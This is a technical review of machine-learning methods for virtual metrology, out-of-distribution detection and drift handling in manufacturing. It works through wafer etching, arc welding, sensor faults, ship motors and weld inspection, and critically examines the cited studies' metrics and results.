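Most factories measure wafers at fixed intervals, so they may measure many ordinary wafers and miss the informative ones. A Gaussian process offers an alternative, since it can estimate its uncertainty before anyone measures the wafer. With a single earlier wafer and no measurement noise, the formula is

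variance = s²(1 − ρ²)

where s² is the variance before any measurement and ρ is the correlation that the model expects between the two wafers' etch rates, given how similar their readings are. If ρ is 0.9, only 19% of the original variance remains, and a new measurement would add little. If ρ is 0.3, 91% remains, and the wafer is worth measuring.

Han, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a system on this principle in *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods*, a paper with co-authors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their online Gaussian process starts with very few measured wafers and updates as new measurements arrive. Its uncertainty and the needs of process control determine when to measure. On public data from a polishing process, it followed both gradual drift and sudden shifts, and needed fewer measurements to stay accurate.

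*Gaussian process regression for virtual metrology of microchip quality*, a 2017 thesis, applied that method to about 32,000 wafers from a deposition process, all with measured film thicknesses. The Gaussian process was about 10% more accurate on average than a linear model based on partial least squares (PLS).

A fitted Gaussian process misses the same changes as the two indices, because its variance depends only on the readings. After a service, the variance may therefore stay low even though the predictions are wrong, which delays the measurement that would reveal the error. A factory can avoid this by measuring the first few wafers after a service, whatever the model's uncertainty. Lynn and his co-authors similarly suggest measuring more often when a tool enters an unfamiliar state.

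### Transferring models between tools

A factory with hundreds of chambers can't easily build a new model for each. Gentner, Kyek and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enhancing Scalability of Virtual Metrology* that even chambers of the same machine differ, so copying a model from one to another is difficult too. Moving a model to another chamber is much like using it after major maintenance, since in both cases the sensor readings and their relation to the wafer can change at the same time.

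*Improving Virtual Metrology Predictions via Transfer Learning and Active Learning* (Loh, 2026) tested transfer learning on data from the disk-drive maker Seagate. The method trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees, where data are plentiful. It then uses a few labelled wafers to adapt the forest to a different factory, process stage or type of measurement. Finally, it selects the wafers on which the trees' predictions differ most, has them measured and retrains the forest.

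The full paper, *Improving Virtual Metrology Predictions via Parameter-Based Transfer Learning and Active Learning*, gives results for nine targets. Adapting the forest reduced the mean absolute error on eight of them, in one case from 18.7 to 5.7, compared with a model trained only on the target's own data. On the ninth, it raised the error from 11.6 to 15.4. But the model trained only on the target's data was a weak baseline, since it did worse on all nine targets than always predicting the average would have.

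In the paper's own table, the additional measurements increased the mean absolute error on five of the nine targets, although the paper states that they reduced it further in most cases. The root-mean-square error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, rose on six. The most uncertain wafers may have been untypical, which was also a problem with choosing unusual spectra at the melamine plant.

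Another approach is to keep one shared model and correct it separately for each tool. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, a study by two Korean universities and Samsung, call their version GRAPE. It starts with a linear model that never changes after training. One correction adjusts the influence of readings whose relation to the wafer seems to be shifting. A second adds a running average of recent errors for each tool and chamber, much like the bias updates that other soft sensors use:

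new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × latest error

A larger α makes the average react faster but also makes it less steady. For extreme shifts, an additional, faster correction changes by half of the latest error each time.

The researchers tested GRAPE on two sets of etching data, with 899 and 5,798 wafers. They trained and adjusted the models on earlier wafers and kept the latest 60% for the final test. The root-mean-square errors in that test were:

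| Method | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear model | 1.297 | 1.138 |
| Linear model refitted on a moving window | 0.728 | 0.854 |
| GRAPE without the tool and chamber correction | 1.233 | 1.131 |
| Full GRAPE | 0.210 | 0.796 |

On the first data set, which contains an abrupt shift, GRAPE clearly beat the moving window, whose predictions fluctuated a lot after the shift. Nearly all of the gain disappeared without the tool and chamber correction, so most of the shift's effect was probably a simple offset that a factory could fix without retraining. The error also rose from 0.210 to 0.734 when the researchers replaced the fixed linear model with a small neural network and kept the corrections. On the second set, GRAPE improved on the moving window by only about 7% and explained just 21% of the variation between wafers.

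Choi and colleagues assume that each wafer's true value arrives before the model predicts the next one. Under this assumption, the fast correction alone would shrink a sudden offset to about 6% of its original size after four wafers. In the etch chamber that Lynn and colleagues studied, four measurements would span about 90 wafers, or most of a day, plus the hours of waiting for each result. Until the first measurement after maintenance arrives, neither GRAPE nor a moving window can respond to the change, and the factory has to rely on the GSI, the RI or the model's own uncertainty for a warning.

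## Updating an arc welding model only when new welds look unfamiliar

A technician has to saw through an arc weld to check its inside, so labeling a weld destroys the part. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of labels needed by updating their quality model only when an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flagged new welds as unfamiliar. In a simulation, this cut the number of updates by two thirds with little lasting loss of performance. However, the study doesn't establish that the detector triggered updates at the right times.

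In gas metal arc welding, an electric arc melts a wire as the machine feeds it towards the joint, and the molten metal hardens into a seam. The machine pulses the current, so current and voltage repeat a similar pattern in every cycle. A rule-based program splits the recordings into these cycles. In the public version of the data, *Metal Arc Welding* (2025), each cycle consists of 200 voltage and 200 current values, from sensors that took 100,000 readings a second.

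The labels come from cross-sections taken at set intervals along the seam. Staff at the welding company FEF sawed out the samples, embedded and prepared them, and examined the cut surface, according to *Analysesystem zum qualitätsmotivierten Inline-Monitoring für Schweißprozesse auf Basis von Methoden künstlicher Intelligenz*, the German final report on the underlying project by Maack, Hahn and colleagues. A cross-section shows only one spot, so the project also used visual inspection and laser scans of the surface to judge the rest of the seam. Each cycle in the study is labeled either satisfactory or substandard.

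Hahn and colleagues trained the model only on overlap joints, in which one sheet lies partly on top of the other. They tested it on T-joints, in which one sheet stands upright on the other. Heat flows away differently in a T-joint, which subtly changes the current and voltage.

| Data | Joint | Cycles | Satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Overlap | 48,758 | 38% |
| Validation | Overlap | 4,676 | 53% |
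| Test | T-joint | 104,531 | 56% |

The 157,965 cycles in the table are not all independent examples, because cycles from the same weld share the same sheets, settings and often the same label. In another data set from the project, 102 welds produced 40,313 cycles, or about 395 each. At that rate, the cycles in the table would come from only about 400 welds. The share of satisfactory cycles also differs a lot between the two sets of overlap joints, so joint type is not the only thing that varies.

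### From a signal to a sequence of tokens

The first part of the model is a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). Like the autoencoder in the injection-moulding study, it compresses a signal and rebuilds it, but its compressed form is discrete (Paul, 2021, *Vector-Quantized Variational Autoencoders*). The encoder turns a cycle into several vectors (short lists of numbers) and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each entry's number is called a *token*, so a cycle becomes a sequence of tokens such as 17, 4, 92. In *Self Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Patel (2023) used the same design on images, with a codebook of 256 entries.

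The second part is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It reads the tokens and learns both to predict the next one and to classify the weld. Hahn and colleagues tried input sequences of one to ten cycles. They trained the transformer on next-token prediction for 30 passes through the data, with two passes on classification after every tenth pass, and finished with five passes on classification.

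Predicting tokens requires no labels, and it also gives the OOD score:

S_AR = −(1/T) × [log p(z₁) + log p(z₂ | z₁) + … + log p(z_T | z₁, …, z_{T−1})]

Here T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the transformer gave to the token that came next. This quantity is the average negative log-likelihood of the sequence, which Hahn and colleagues call the autoregressive loss.

Suppose the transformer gives the three tokens in a cycle probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the score is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.92)/3, or 0.61. In an unfamiliar cycle, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which gives (0.69 + 2.30 + 3.00)/3, or 2.00. All three tokens in the second cycle may be common, but the score rises because their order was rare in the training data, just as an ordinary pressure can be unusual at a particular engine speed.

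Averaging makes the score insensitive to brief events. If one token has a probability of 0.001 and the other 59 have an average score of 0.61, the overall score rises only to 0.72. An unfamiliar signal can also be easy to predict. If the arc goes out, the encoder may keep producing the same token, and after a few repeats the transformer may assign that token a high probability. The score could then be lower than for a normal weld.

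### The other scores in the comparison

The VQ-VAE gives two more scores without further training. *Reconstruction error* is the mean squared difference between the original signal and the rebuilt one. *Quantisation error* is the mean squared distance between the encoder's vectors and the codebook entries that replace them, so it measures what the tokens leave out. If the current in a T-joint peaks slightly higher but still maps to the same tokens, the quantisation error can change even though the autoregressive loss cannot. Quantisation error and autoregressive loss therefore complement each other, somewhat as T² and the Q residual do at the melamine plant.

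Hahn and colleagues found reconstruction error less useful than autoregressive loss. They suggest that the VQ-VAE can rebuild signals from unfamiliar welds quite well even though the classifier performs poorly on them. Autoencoders in general have this problem as detectors, because one that has learnt to rebuild many kinds of signal gives low reconstruction errors on inputs that the prediction model has never seen.

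Other scores use the classifier's output. *Maximum softmax probability* is the probability of the class that the model considers most likely. PyTorch-OOD, a software library of detectors, puts a minus sign in front so that a higher score means a less familiar input:

score = −max_y σ_y(f(x)/T)

Here f(x) is the network's raw output, σ turns it into probabilities, and T is now a temperature that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. A prediction of 95% gives a score of −0.95, and one of 55% gives −0.55. This score can mislead because a classifier can be very confident about an input unlike its training data, as in the tablet powder example.

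*ODIN* tries to improve on maximum softmax probability by changing each input slightly to make the model more confident, and by dividing the model's raw outputs by a high temperature. Changing the input tends to raise confidence more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. But with only two classes, the temperature does not affect the ranking, because the larger probability depends only on the gap between the two raw outputs, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps them in the same order. In the welding study, ODIN could therefore gain only from changing the inputs, and it did worse than maximum softmax probability on the same transformer.

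*Vacuity* measures how little evidence the network has for any class. It comes from evidential deep learning, in which the network gives each class an amount of evidence instead of a probability. With K classes and evidence e₁ to e_K,

vacuity = K / (K + e₁ + … + e_K)

If a weld has 9 units of evidence for each of the two classes, its vacuity is 2/20, or 0.1. If it has no evidence for either, its vacuity is 1. Both cases give each class a probability of 50%, so maximum softmax probability cannot distinguish a borderline weld from an unknown one, whereas vacuity can. Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this approach needs only one network. Measuring committee disagreement at the melamine plant took 20 models.

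*Mahalanobis distance* is the same kind of distance as T², but here it applies to the features that a neural network computes in its layers. It works best when the features of familiar inputs cluster tightly around their averages. It performed poorly, so Hahn and colleagues conclude that such a simple distance cannot capture shifts in welding data.

The change of joint is hard to detect partly because overlap joints and T-joints are similar. According to DataEval's tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, detection rates fall when new data resemble the training data. A new power source would probably be easier to detect. Maack and colleagues replaced a Fronius machine with one from EWM and found that the two shaped the current differently even at the same settings. The 2025 comparison covers only the change of joint.

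### A threshold set by the model's errors

Autoencoder-based detectors often set their threshold using only familiar data. By default, DataEval's *Out of Distribution Data* flags any input whose reconstruction error falls in the top percentile of errors on the training data. Hahn and colleagues instead used the validation data, which contain only overlap joints, to choose the threshold that best separates the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

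The criterion is *Youden's J*:

J = (share of wrong predictions above the threshold) − (share of correct predictions above the threshold)

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 cycles, of which the model classifies 650 correctly and 350 wrongly. If 210 of the wrong predictions (60%) and 130 of the correct ones (20%) lie above a threshold of 2.0, J is 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 catches 280 of the wrong predictions (80%) but also 325 of the correct ones (50%), which reduces J to 0.3, so 2.0 is the better threshold.

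The selected threshold flags 340 of the 1,000 cycles, although they all come from a familiar type of joint. If the threshold were used to detect new data, these flags would be far too many false alarms. It makes more sense as a test for likely prediction errors, which matter more to a plant than unfamiliar signals. The method also requires no examples of the shift that the detector will have to find.

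This method assumes that the same score level also indicates errors on new kinds of weld. Errors on overlap joints may come mostly from borderline welds or imprecise labels, which don't necessarily have unusual signals. If correct and wrong predictions have almost the same scores, J is close to zero everywhere and the location of its highest point depends largely on chance. J also gives the two shares equal weight, regardless of what a missed bad weld or an unnecessary cross-section costs.

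### A metric that depends only on a ratio

To compare the detectors, Hahn and colleagues introduced their own metric instead of using AUROC or FPR95:

OOD-Score = (β × ID + ID − OOD) / (β × ID + ID)

ID is the model's performance on in-distribution data, and OOD is its performance on out-of-distribution data. In the main results, performance is measured by the *F1-score*, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's positive predictions that are right and the share of actual positives it finds. The researchers wanted to reward a model that does well on familiar data and clearly worse on unfamiliar data, and they set β to 0.5 to balance the two aims.

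The formula simplifies to 1 − OOD/((1 + β) × ID), or 1 − OOD/(1.5 × ID) when β is 0.5. Only the ratio of the two F1-scores matters, so the metric does not reward good performance on familiar data as intended. A model with F1-scores of 0.9 (ID) and 0.6 (OOD) gets 0.56, and so does one with 0.6 and 0.4. Changing β would change the spread of the scores but not their ranking.

The metric also penalises models that perform well on new data. A model with an F1-score of 0.8 on both familiar and unfamiliar data gets 0.33, while a model with 0.6 on familiar data and 0.3 on unfamiliar data gets 0.67, although it is worse on both.

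A score of 0.33 therefore means that the model did equally well on both groups. The following table gives the results for the VQ-VAE transformer, averaged over five training runs, and the ratio that each average implies:

| Detector | OOD-Score | F1 on the OOD group divided by F1 on the ID group |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive loss | 0.35 ± 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Vacuity | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 1.05 |
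| Reconstruction error | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 1.08 |
| ODIN | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 1.13 |
| Quantisation error | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.05 ± 0.14 | 1.43 |

With the best detector, the model's F1-score was only about 2.5% lower on the OOD group than on the ID group. With five of the seven detectors, it was higher on the OOD group. The ± figures are standard deviations, so the average for autoregressive loss has a standard error of about 0.04. That average is not reliably different from vacuity's average or from 0.33, the value that indicates no difference.

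The implications for the detectors depend on which cycles belong to each group. Each detector probably forms its own groups from the cycles it accepts and the cycles it flags. The paper refers to an OOD test set, which suggests the T-joints, but if the groups were simply overlap joints and T-joints, every detector would get the same score with a given classifier, because the classifier's predictions do not depend on the detector. The scores instead range from 0.05 to 0.35. The paper does not state how the groups are formed, so anyone who plans to use the metric should check the researchers' released code.

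If that reading is right, a flag from the best detector hardly indicates that a prediction is wrong, and the model does better on the cycles that Mahalanobis distance flags than on those it accepts. Differences in the mix of labels may explain some of this. A model that guesses at random has an F1-score of 0.44 in a group where 40% of cycles are positive and 0.55 in one where 60% are, so scores can differ by nearly a quarter even when the model has no skill in either group.

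Autoregressive loss may still be good at distinguishing T-joints from overlap joints. Maack and colleagues report that it detected OOD data more accurately than reconstruction or quantisation error when they trained on overlap joints and tested on T-joints, but they give no numbers. An AUROC for the two joint types would measure this directly.

The classifier makes many errors. The best model in the study, the VQ-VAE transformer, was 65% accurate. Always answering "satisfactory" would be right 53% of the time on the validation data and 56% on the T-joints.

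### Catastrophic forgetting and experience replay

After the detector flags a batch and technicians label it, the model has to learn the new welds without becoming less accurate on the old ones. Training a network on new data can erase what it learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens because the model uses the same weights for every kind of weld, and training on T-joints alone adjusts those weights to reduce errors on T-joints, even if errors on overlap joints increase.

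Suppose a simple model classifies a weld as satisfactory when the average voltage is above a limit, and the best limit is 24 volts for overlap joints and 26 volts for T-joints. Training on T-joints moves the limit from 24 to 26. The model then rejects every good overlap weld between 24 and 26 volts that it previously accepted.

*Experience replay* counters this by mixing stored examples from earlier production into each update. *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever Changing World* (Bugarin, 2024) places it among the rehearsal methods, one of three families of continual learning. The other two are regularisation methods, which use penalties during training to limit how much the network changes, and architecture methods, which alter the network's structure, for example by adding new parts for new data. Replay requires the plant to store its old data, but Hahn and colleagues point out that historical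 welding data usually remain accessible in manufacturing.

Replay cannot make up for a model that is too simple. Trained on examples of both joints, the model in the voltage example would end up with a limit between 24 and 26 and misclassify some welds of each type. A network can do better if it can distinguish the joints by the shape of the signal and apply different criteria to each.

Maack and colleagues retrained the model on both OOD and historical welds. Accuracy rose from 69% to 81%, and the model improved on unfamiliar and familiar welds without getting worse on the data it had learnt earlier. This is good evidence that labelled examples of new welds help, but weaker evidence that the detector does, because they report no comparison with the same number of new welds chosen another way.

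Replay assumes that old data is still valid, unlike the melamine system, which relies mostly on its newest samples, and the moving windows in chip factories. This suits a workshop that alternates between products, because overlap joints will come back after a run of T-joints. Replay handles concept drift badly. If someone recalibrates the voltage sensor and every reading rises by 2 volts, replaying the stored examples teaches the model an outdated relation between readings and labels. The plant would have to correct or discard the old data first.

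### Seventeen updates in 53 batches

Hahn and colleagues tested the complete procedure in a simulation. A model trained on one welding configuration received 53 successive batches of welds, which gradually introduced new combinations of settings from both joint types. The researchers compared three strategies:

| Strategy | Updates | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | Progressively worse |
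| Update with replay after every batch | 53 | The standard for comparison |
| Update with replay only when autoregressive loss triggers it | 17 | Temporarily lower in batches 10–15, close to constant updating after batch 20 |

According to Hahn and colleagues, continual learning systems in manufacturing commonly update whenever a setting changes. But Maack and colleagues found that some changes in welding parameters left the signals the same. Updating the model after such a change would waste cross-sections if weld quality also stayed the same, but it might not. A thicker sheet, for example, might need more heat to fuse properly even if the current and voltage look normal. The detector would then skip a batch that should have been labeled and used to update the model.

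The paper's figure of 67.9% less labelling counts labelling rounds and comes from skipping 36 of the 53 updates. The saving in destroyed parts is smaller if flagged batches contain more welds than the others or need more cross-sections. A plant may also have to cut open some welds from every batch for ordinary quality checks, which would provide labels for the model without destroying more parts.

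The fall in performance lasted about six batches, or a ninth of the simulated production. The researchers attribute it to the model adapting to new configurations. For welds in a car body, six batches of poorer predictions could cost more than the avoided cross-sections would have. The paper plots the three strategies as curves without giving an average for each, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

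The paper also does not specify how flagged cycles trigger an update. The system starts one when the detector finds samples above the threshold, but a single cycle is unlikely to be enough. With a threshold from Youden's J, nearly every batch would probably contain some flagged cycles, and the system would have updated far more than 17 times. It may average the score over a batch or require a minimum share of flagged cycles. A plant copying the method needs such a rule, which largely determines how often it will update the model.

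The simulation's good result seems to conflict with the metric's weak one. One explanation is that the detector works better on batches than on single cycles. A flag may be a poor guide to whether the model has misclassified a cycle, but an average over hundreds of cycles can still show clearly that a batch differs from the training data. A batch of new welds is useful for retraining.

Almost any 17 updates may also have worked. The batches changed gradually, so the model may have needed only some recent examples at reasonable intervals. The comparison cannot rule this out, because it includes no strategy that updates equally often at other times. Updating after every third batch would also give 17 updates, two of them in batches 10–15. A stricter test would choose 17 batches at random, repeat the simulation many times and count how often the detector's choice does better. The study supports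 updating less often, but it does not test whether the detector's timing is useful.

A workshop knows from its production plan when it will switch from overlap joints to T-joints, and could label a few welds when the switch happens. The detector would have to beat this simple rule, at least for planned changes. It may be most useful for changes that nobody has recorded.

The simulation covers only one detector and one updating method. Demontis (2025) benchmarked more than 450 combinations of OOD detection and continual learning, so a plant has many alternatives.

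### Trials in production

A carmaker supplied the project with data from its production of body parts, which were welded by cold metal transfer, a low-heat process. The current in this process rises a second time within each cycle, so the researchers had to adapt the program that cuts the signal into cycles. Otherwise, the program might have cut the signal in the wrong places, causing a detector to flag good welds. The team also couldn't reach the torch, so it measured the voltage at the power source, which changed the shape of the voltage curve. The recordings included the robot's movements between welds, which the model had to learn to ignore.

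The carmaker then could not supply any quality labels, so nobody could check the model's predictions on its welds. A detector could have flagged this data as unfamiliar, but the plant could not have retrained the model in response. The team moved the trial to FEF's own production and retrained the model on the 102 welds mentioned earlier, reaching 79% accuracy on test data. Even this successful transfer to a new process required about a hundred labelled welds.

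At FEF, the team deliberately disturbed the process by moving the torch out of position, misplacing or dirtying the sheets, interrupting the weld, choosing wrong settings and fitting a contact tube too wide for the wire. Some of these disturbances still produced good welds. The team repeated only the disturbances that had led to bad welds and added the results to the training data. This gave the model more examples of real defects, but it may also have trained it to associate disturbed signals with bad welds.

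An OOD alarm could come from any of these disturbances or from a new product. If the contact tube is too wide, the model may benefit from learning what the resulting defects look like, but the plant should replace the tube first. The autoregressive loss could help narrow down the cause because it is a sum over tokens, and the least expected tokens show where in the cycle the signal departs from the usual pattern. TMDT's *Dashboard on real welding data* (2026) describes EXCODER, a later method from the same research group that explains a classification through the discrete tokens instead of the raw signal. A welder would still have to work out whether an odd stretch of voltage comes from a worn part, a dirty sheet or a new type of joint.

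## Telling a fault from a lasting change in machine monitoring and optical inspection

A detector's flag on machine readings or inspection images can have four causes, and only the last is a reason to retrain the model.

| Cause | Example | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray sample | One blurred picture | Discard the result and leave the model alone | The next samples look normal |
| Failing sensor | A temperature sensor that reads higher every week | Repair or recalibrate the sensor | Related sensors stay the same, or a reference instrument disagrees |
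| Failing machine | A worn bearing | Service the machine, or stop it | Related sensors change too, no planned change explains it, and an inspection finds damage |
| Lasting legitimate change | A more powerful cooling fan | Correct or retrain the model | The log records the change, the readings stay at the new level, and reference measurements show a healthy machine or good parts |

The plant's records are usually the easiest evidence to get. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) advises staff to distinguish intentional changes, such as a new set point, throughput or product grade, from real upsets, such as failed sensors or fouled heat exchangers. It adds that the two differ subtly in how the process moves. In one test reported in *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018), the static indexes,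 which measure how far the process is from its usual state, kept raising alarms. The dynamic index, which measures whether the process is moving in an unusual way, raised an alarm and then returned to normal. The paper attributes this to a normal change of operating condition. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because a controller can also settle a process around a fault, for example by opening a valve further to compensate for a blocked filter.

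### Finding a failing sensor

A sensor's reading is the true value plus the sensor's bias and some noise. If the level reading for a water tank slowly climbs by 3 cm, either the water or the bias has risen by 3 cm. The readings are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two. Klymenko (2026) proves this in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* and describes two kinds of outside information that help identify the cause.

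A physical limit on how fast the true value can change helps reveal sensor faults. In Klymenko's simulated tank, the pump can change the level by at most 0.075 cm per second, so a jump of 3 cm in one second must come from the sensor. A slow sensor drift passes this test, but a second sensor that measures how fast the true value is changing can catch it. In a real tank, flow meters could do this. If the level reading climbs while as much water leaves the tank as enters it, the level sensor is drifting.

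In a test on simulated data, the method detected 207 sensor drifts using one sensor, but attributed only two of them to the instrument and 176 to the process. With a second sensor, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly. The second sensor had little noise and never failed, so a real plant would probably gain less from adding one. Some faults are easy to recognise with only one sensor, such as a reading that freezes at its last value or suddenly gets noisier.

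Klymenko added artificial faults to signals recorded from a water-circulation rig. The method detected 81% of events in these signals and attributed 85% of those correctly. It also raised 3.6 false alarms an hour for each sensor, or about 86 a day, which is far too many for unattended use. The method puts a failing machine and a legitimate change in the same category, "process change", although telling them apart is the harder part of deciding whether to retrain.

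### Faults and maintenance on ship motors

In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, Tveten and Stakkeland (2024) studied this problem on 45 electric motors that drive ships. A model predicts the temperature of each motor's windings from its power, speed, torque and cooling. The monitoring system raises an alarm when the measured temperature stays too far above the prediction. On several ships, the measured temperatures suddenly shifted. In the example shown, the motor then stayed about 7 degrees cooler than predicted. The researchers later traced the shifts to maintenance that had changed the cooling.

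A cooler motor weakens the monitoring, because a winding that is 7 degrees too hot would then match the prediction exactly. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the average recent error from later errors, much like a bias update, and leave the model unchanged.

They distinguish faults from lasting changes mainly by duration. An overheating fault develops within hours, so they count a shift as drift only if it lasts more than a day. The correction uses only errors older than a set delay, which should exceed the longest possible overheating event. Otherwise the correction could hide a real fault while it was happening.

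Real faults were too rare for a test, so the researchers added simulated ones to the recorded data. After the recorded shifts, continuous correction reduced the share of missed faults from 6.9% to 3.0%. The researchers also reversed the shifts to imitate motors that run hotter after maintenance. With the reversed shifts, correction cut false alarms from 189 to 4 but raised the share of missed faults from 6.4% to 10.5%. Without correction, the errors were already closer to the alarm level, so faults were easier to catch.

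The number of affected sensors is also useful, but limited, evidence. Each motor has six temperature sensors in its windings. A change in cooling should affect all six, so the drift score adds them up. But a hot spot or a broken sensor may affect only one. Because propulsion motors are expensive, it seems safer to treat a rise in a single sensor's reading as a hot spot until someone has checked it.

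### Shifts in five condition-monitoring datasets

This kind of diagnosis is necessary even with a good detector. In *Robust Distribution-Aware Ensemble Learning for Multi-Sensor Systems*, Goodarzi, Schauer and Schütze (2025) of Saarland University tested such a detector on six tasks built from five public datasets. In each task, a model learns to recognise wear or damage under one condition, and the detector has to flag recordings from other conditions.

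For each sensor, an automated machine learning search tries 100 neural network designs and keeps the five that do best on validation data. Each network gives a probability for every class, so the hydraulic system, with 17 sensors and four classes, produces 17 × 5 × 4 = 340 numbers per recording. The OOD score is the distance from these numbers to those of the most similar training recording. A recording can therefore get a high score when the networks' predictions differ from one another in a way that never occurred in training.

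| Task | What changed | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear of an electromechanical axis | A different unit of the device | 100% | 0% |
| Pressure fault in a hydraulic accumulator | Cooler performance, from 100% to 20% or 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Hydraulic valve fault | The same | 100% | 0% |
| Damage to a carbon-fibre plate | The position of the damage | 75.7% | 61.7% |
| Bearing damage (Paderborn) | Speed, torque or force on the bearing | 92.0% | 21.7% |
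| Bearing damage (Case Western Reserve) | Motor load | 81.8% | 45.1% |

Goodarzi and colleagues summarise these results as an average AUROC of 90% and an average FPR95 of 20%. An FPR95 of 20% means that a detector set to accept 95% of normal recordings also accepts one in five shifted recordings. If 10 of every 1,000 recordings are shifted, the detector catches eight of them but also flags about 50 normal ones, so only about one flag in seven marks a shifted recording.

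The Paderborn bearings were the only task in the study with an FPR95 near the average. A plant might get a perfect detector, or one that misses more than half of the shifted recordings. The three perfect results come from only two machines. On the hydraulic one, a much simpler score based on each signal's mean, variance and shape did almost as well. Misses matter less when a shift lasts. With the Case Western Reserve bearings, a new load would cause about 55 flags per 100 recordings instead of 5, which is easy to notice.

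The researchers also gave the same label to very different kinds of shift, and the OOD score doesn't distinguish between them. A different motor load is a legitimate change, and a plant might retrain for it. A cooler working at 3% needs repair. Damage in a new place on the plate is what the monitoring is supposed to find.

The datasets were not designed to test shift detection, as the researchers acknowledge, and some of the shifts had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy on the plate ranged from about 50% to nearly 100%, depending on where the damage was, while on the axis it fell to around 10%.

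### Repair before retraining at a lamp factory

Mascha (2026), in *Operating Visual Machine Learning Systems in a Manufacturing Environment*, describes a camera that inspects laser welds in car headlight bulbs at an Osram plant in Germany. The first neural network learned from 5,000 pictures taken over three days and was close to 100% accurate on validation data. In production, its accuracy soon fell for several reasons. Some pictures were blurred or overexposed, and the network tended to pass them. Mechanical influences moved the weld within the picture. After a month, welds with two beads of metal appeared, a defect not in the training data. Staff also changed their minds about which welds were acceptable, a form of concept drift that comparing pictures could not reveal.

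To deal with such problems, Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, added a control system around the network. It works as follows:

1. An autoencoder rebuilds each picture, and the error serves as the picture's distance from the training data.
2. If the distance is above the 97th percentile of the training data, the system withholds the result, as the Trikafta line does with unusual spectra. It stores the picture in a buffer for an expert to label.
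3. A control chart follows the average distance over 50 pictures. If it rises more than three standard deviations above its normal level, the system requests a repair or recalibration.
4. If the chart soon raises another alarm, or the buffer is full, the system retrains both the network and the autoencoder on the old data plus the labelled pictures.

The limit for single pictures is meant for stray samples and the chart for lasting shifts. The 2026 dissertation sets a fixed order for responding to a chart alarm. An operator first adjusts the camera settings, then an operator or process engineer looks for a physical cause. A process engineer and a domain expert consider retraining only if neither step helps. Mascha argues that improving a model is pointless while the process is unstable, and retraining is usually the most expensive step.

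The dissertation also proposes that software could adjust the camera, trying settings until the distance is as low as possible. This seems risky if the cause is unknown, because if the welds themselves have changed, the software would be adjusting the camera to make bad welds look normal.

Mascha tested the repair branch by gradually shifting and rotating 7,350 weld pictures. Each repair reset the distortion to zero. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies for good and defective welds.

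| When repairs took place | Repairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 63.5% |
| At fixed intervals | 4 | 84.9% |
| At fixed intervals | 14 | 93.0% |
| When the network's confidence fell | 14 | 96.2% |
| When the average distance rose | 4 | 96.2% |
| After every 50 pictures | 147 | 96.5% |

The distance chart therefore needed four repairs to achieve what the confidence chart achieved with 14. On a second dataset of handwritten digits, the distance chart again needed four repairs, against 18 for the confidence chart, but its accuracy was lower, at 98.2% compared with 99.3%. Every shift in both tests was artificial, and a repair always fixed it. The tests therefore show that the chart can time repairs well, but not that the system can detect when a repair is the wrong response.

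To test the retraining branch, Mascha mixed in about 7,500 pictures from a second camera with different lighting and positioning. Accuracy was 79.6% with no response to the new pictures. Retraining on the first 500 pictures that exceeded the distance limit raised it to 92.6%, while retraining on 500 randomly chosen pictures raised it to 89.6%. Withholding results for all pictures above the limit gave 93.8% without retraining, but left about half of the parts without a result.

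The dissertation's comparison of distance scores suggests that detecting a shift is a different task from predicting whether it will lower accuracy. Autoencoders separated the two cameras almost perfectly, with AUROCs of about 1.00, compared with 0.66 for the network's own uncertainty. The network's uncertainty was better at predicting which artificial distortions would lower accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with less than 0.70 for the autoencoders, though these figures varied a lot between training runs. A plant could reasonably monitor both the autoencoder scores and the network's uncertainty.

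By 2023 the system had run in production for over a year. Mascha reports that repeated retraining reduced misclassifications by several orders of magnitude, but the paper gives no production figures to support this.

### Returning to an earlier model

Sometimes a lasting change returns the plant to an earlier condition. *Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps* (Luys and Verbeke, 2025) describes a detector for this case, designed to fit on a small computer attached to the machine. An autoencoder reduces the sensor data to as few as two numbers, and the detector stores the centre and spread of each class. It flags samples that are too far from the centre of their predicted class. If the share of recent samples flagged exceeds a limit, the detector treats them as drift rather than outliers.

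The system then compares the latest sample with the centres stored for earlier conditions. If one matches, it reuses the model for that condition without new labels or retraining. Otherwise, it collects data, sends them to a server for labelling and retrains the last layers of the model.

The researchers tested this on a motor that ran with a good, a damaged or a misaligned bearing. The motor's speed switched three times between 10 and 30 revolutions per second. Their detector found all three switches after 2.7 samples on average, with no false alarms. A competing method found two, after 8.5 samples on average, and missed the third because it was still collecting data for a retraining that the new method could skip. The new detector used about 224 kilobytes of memory and was 23 times faster, but the researchers measured this on a laptop, not a small device.

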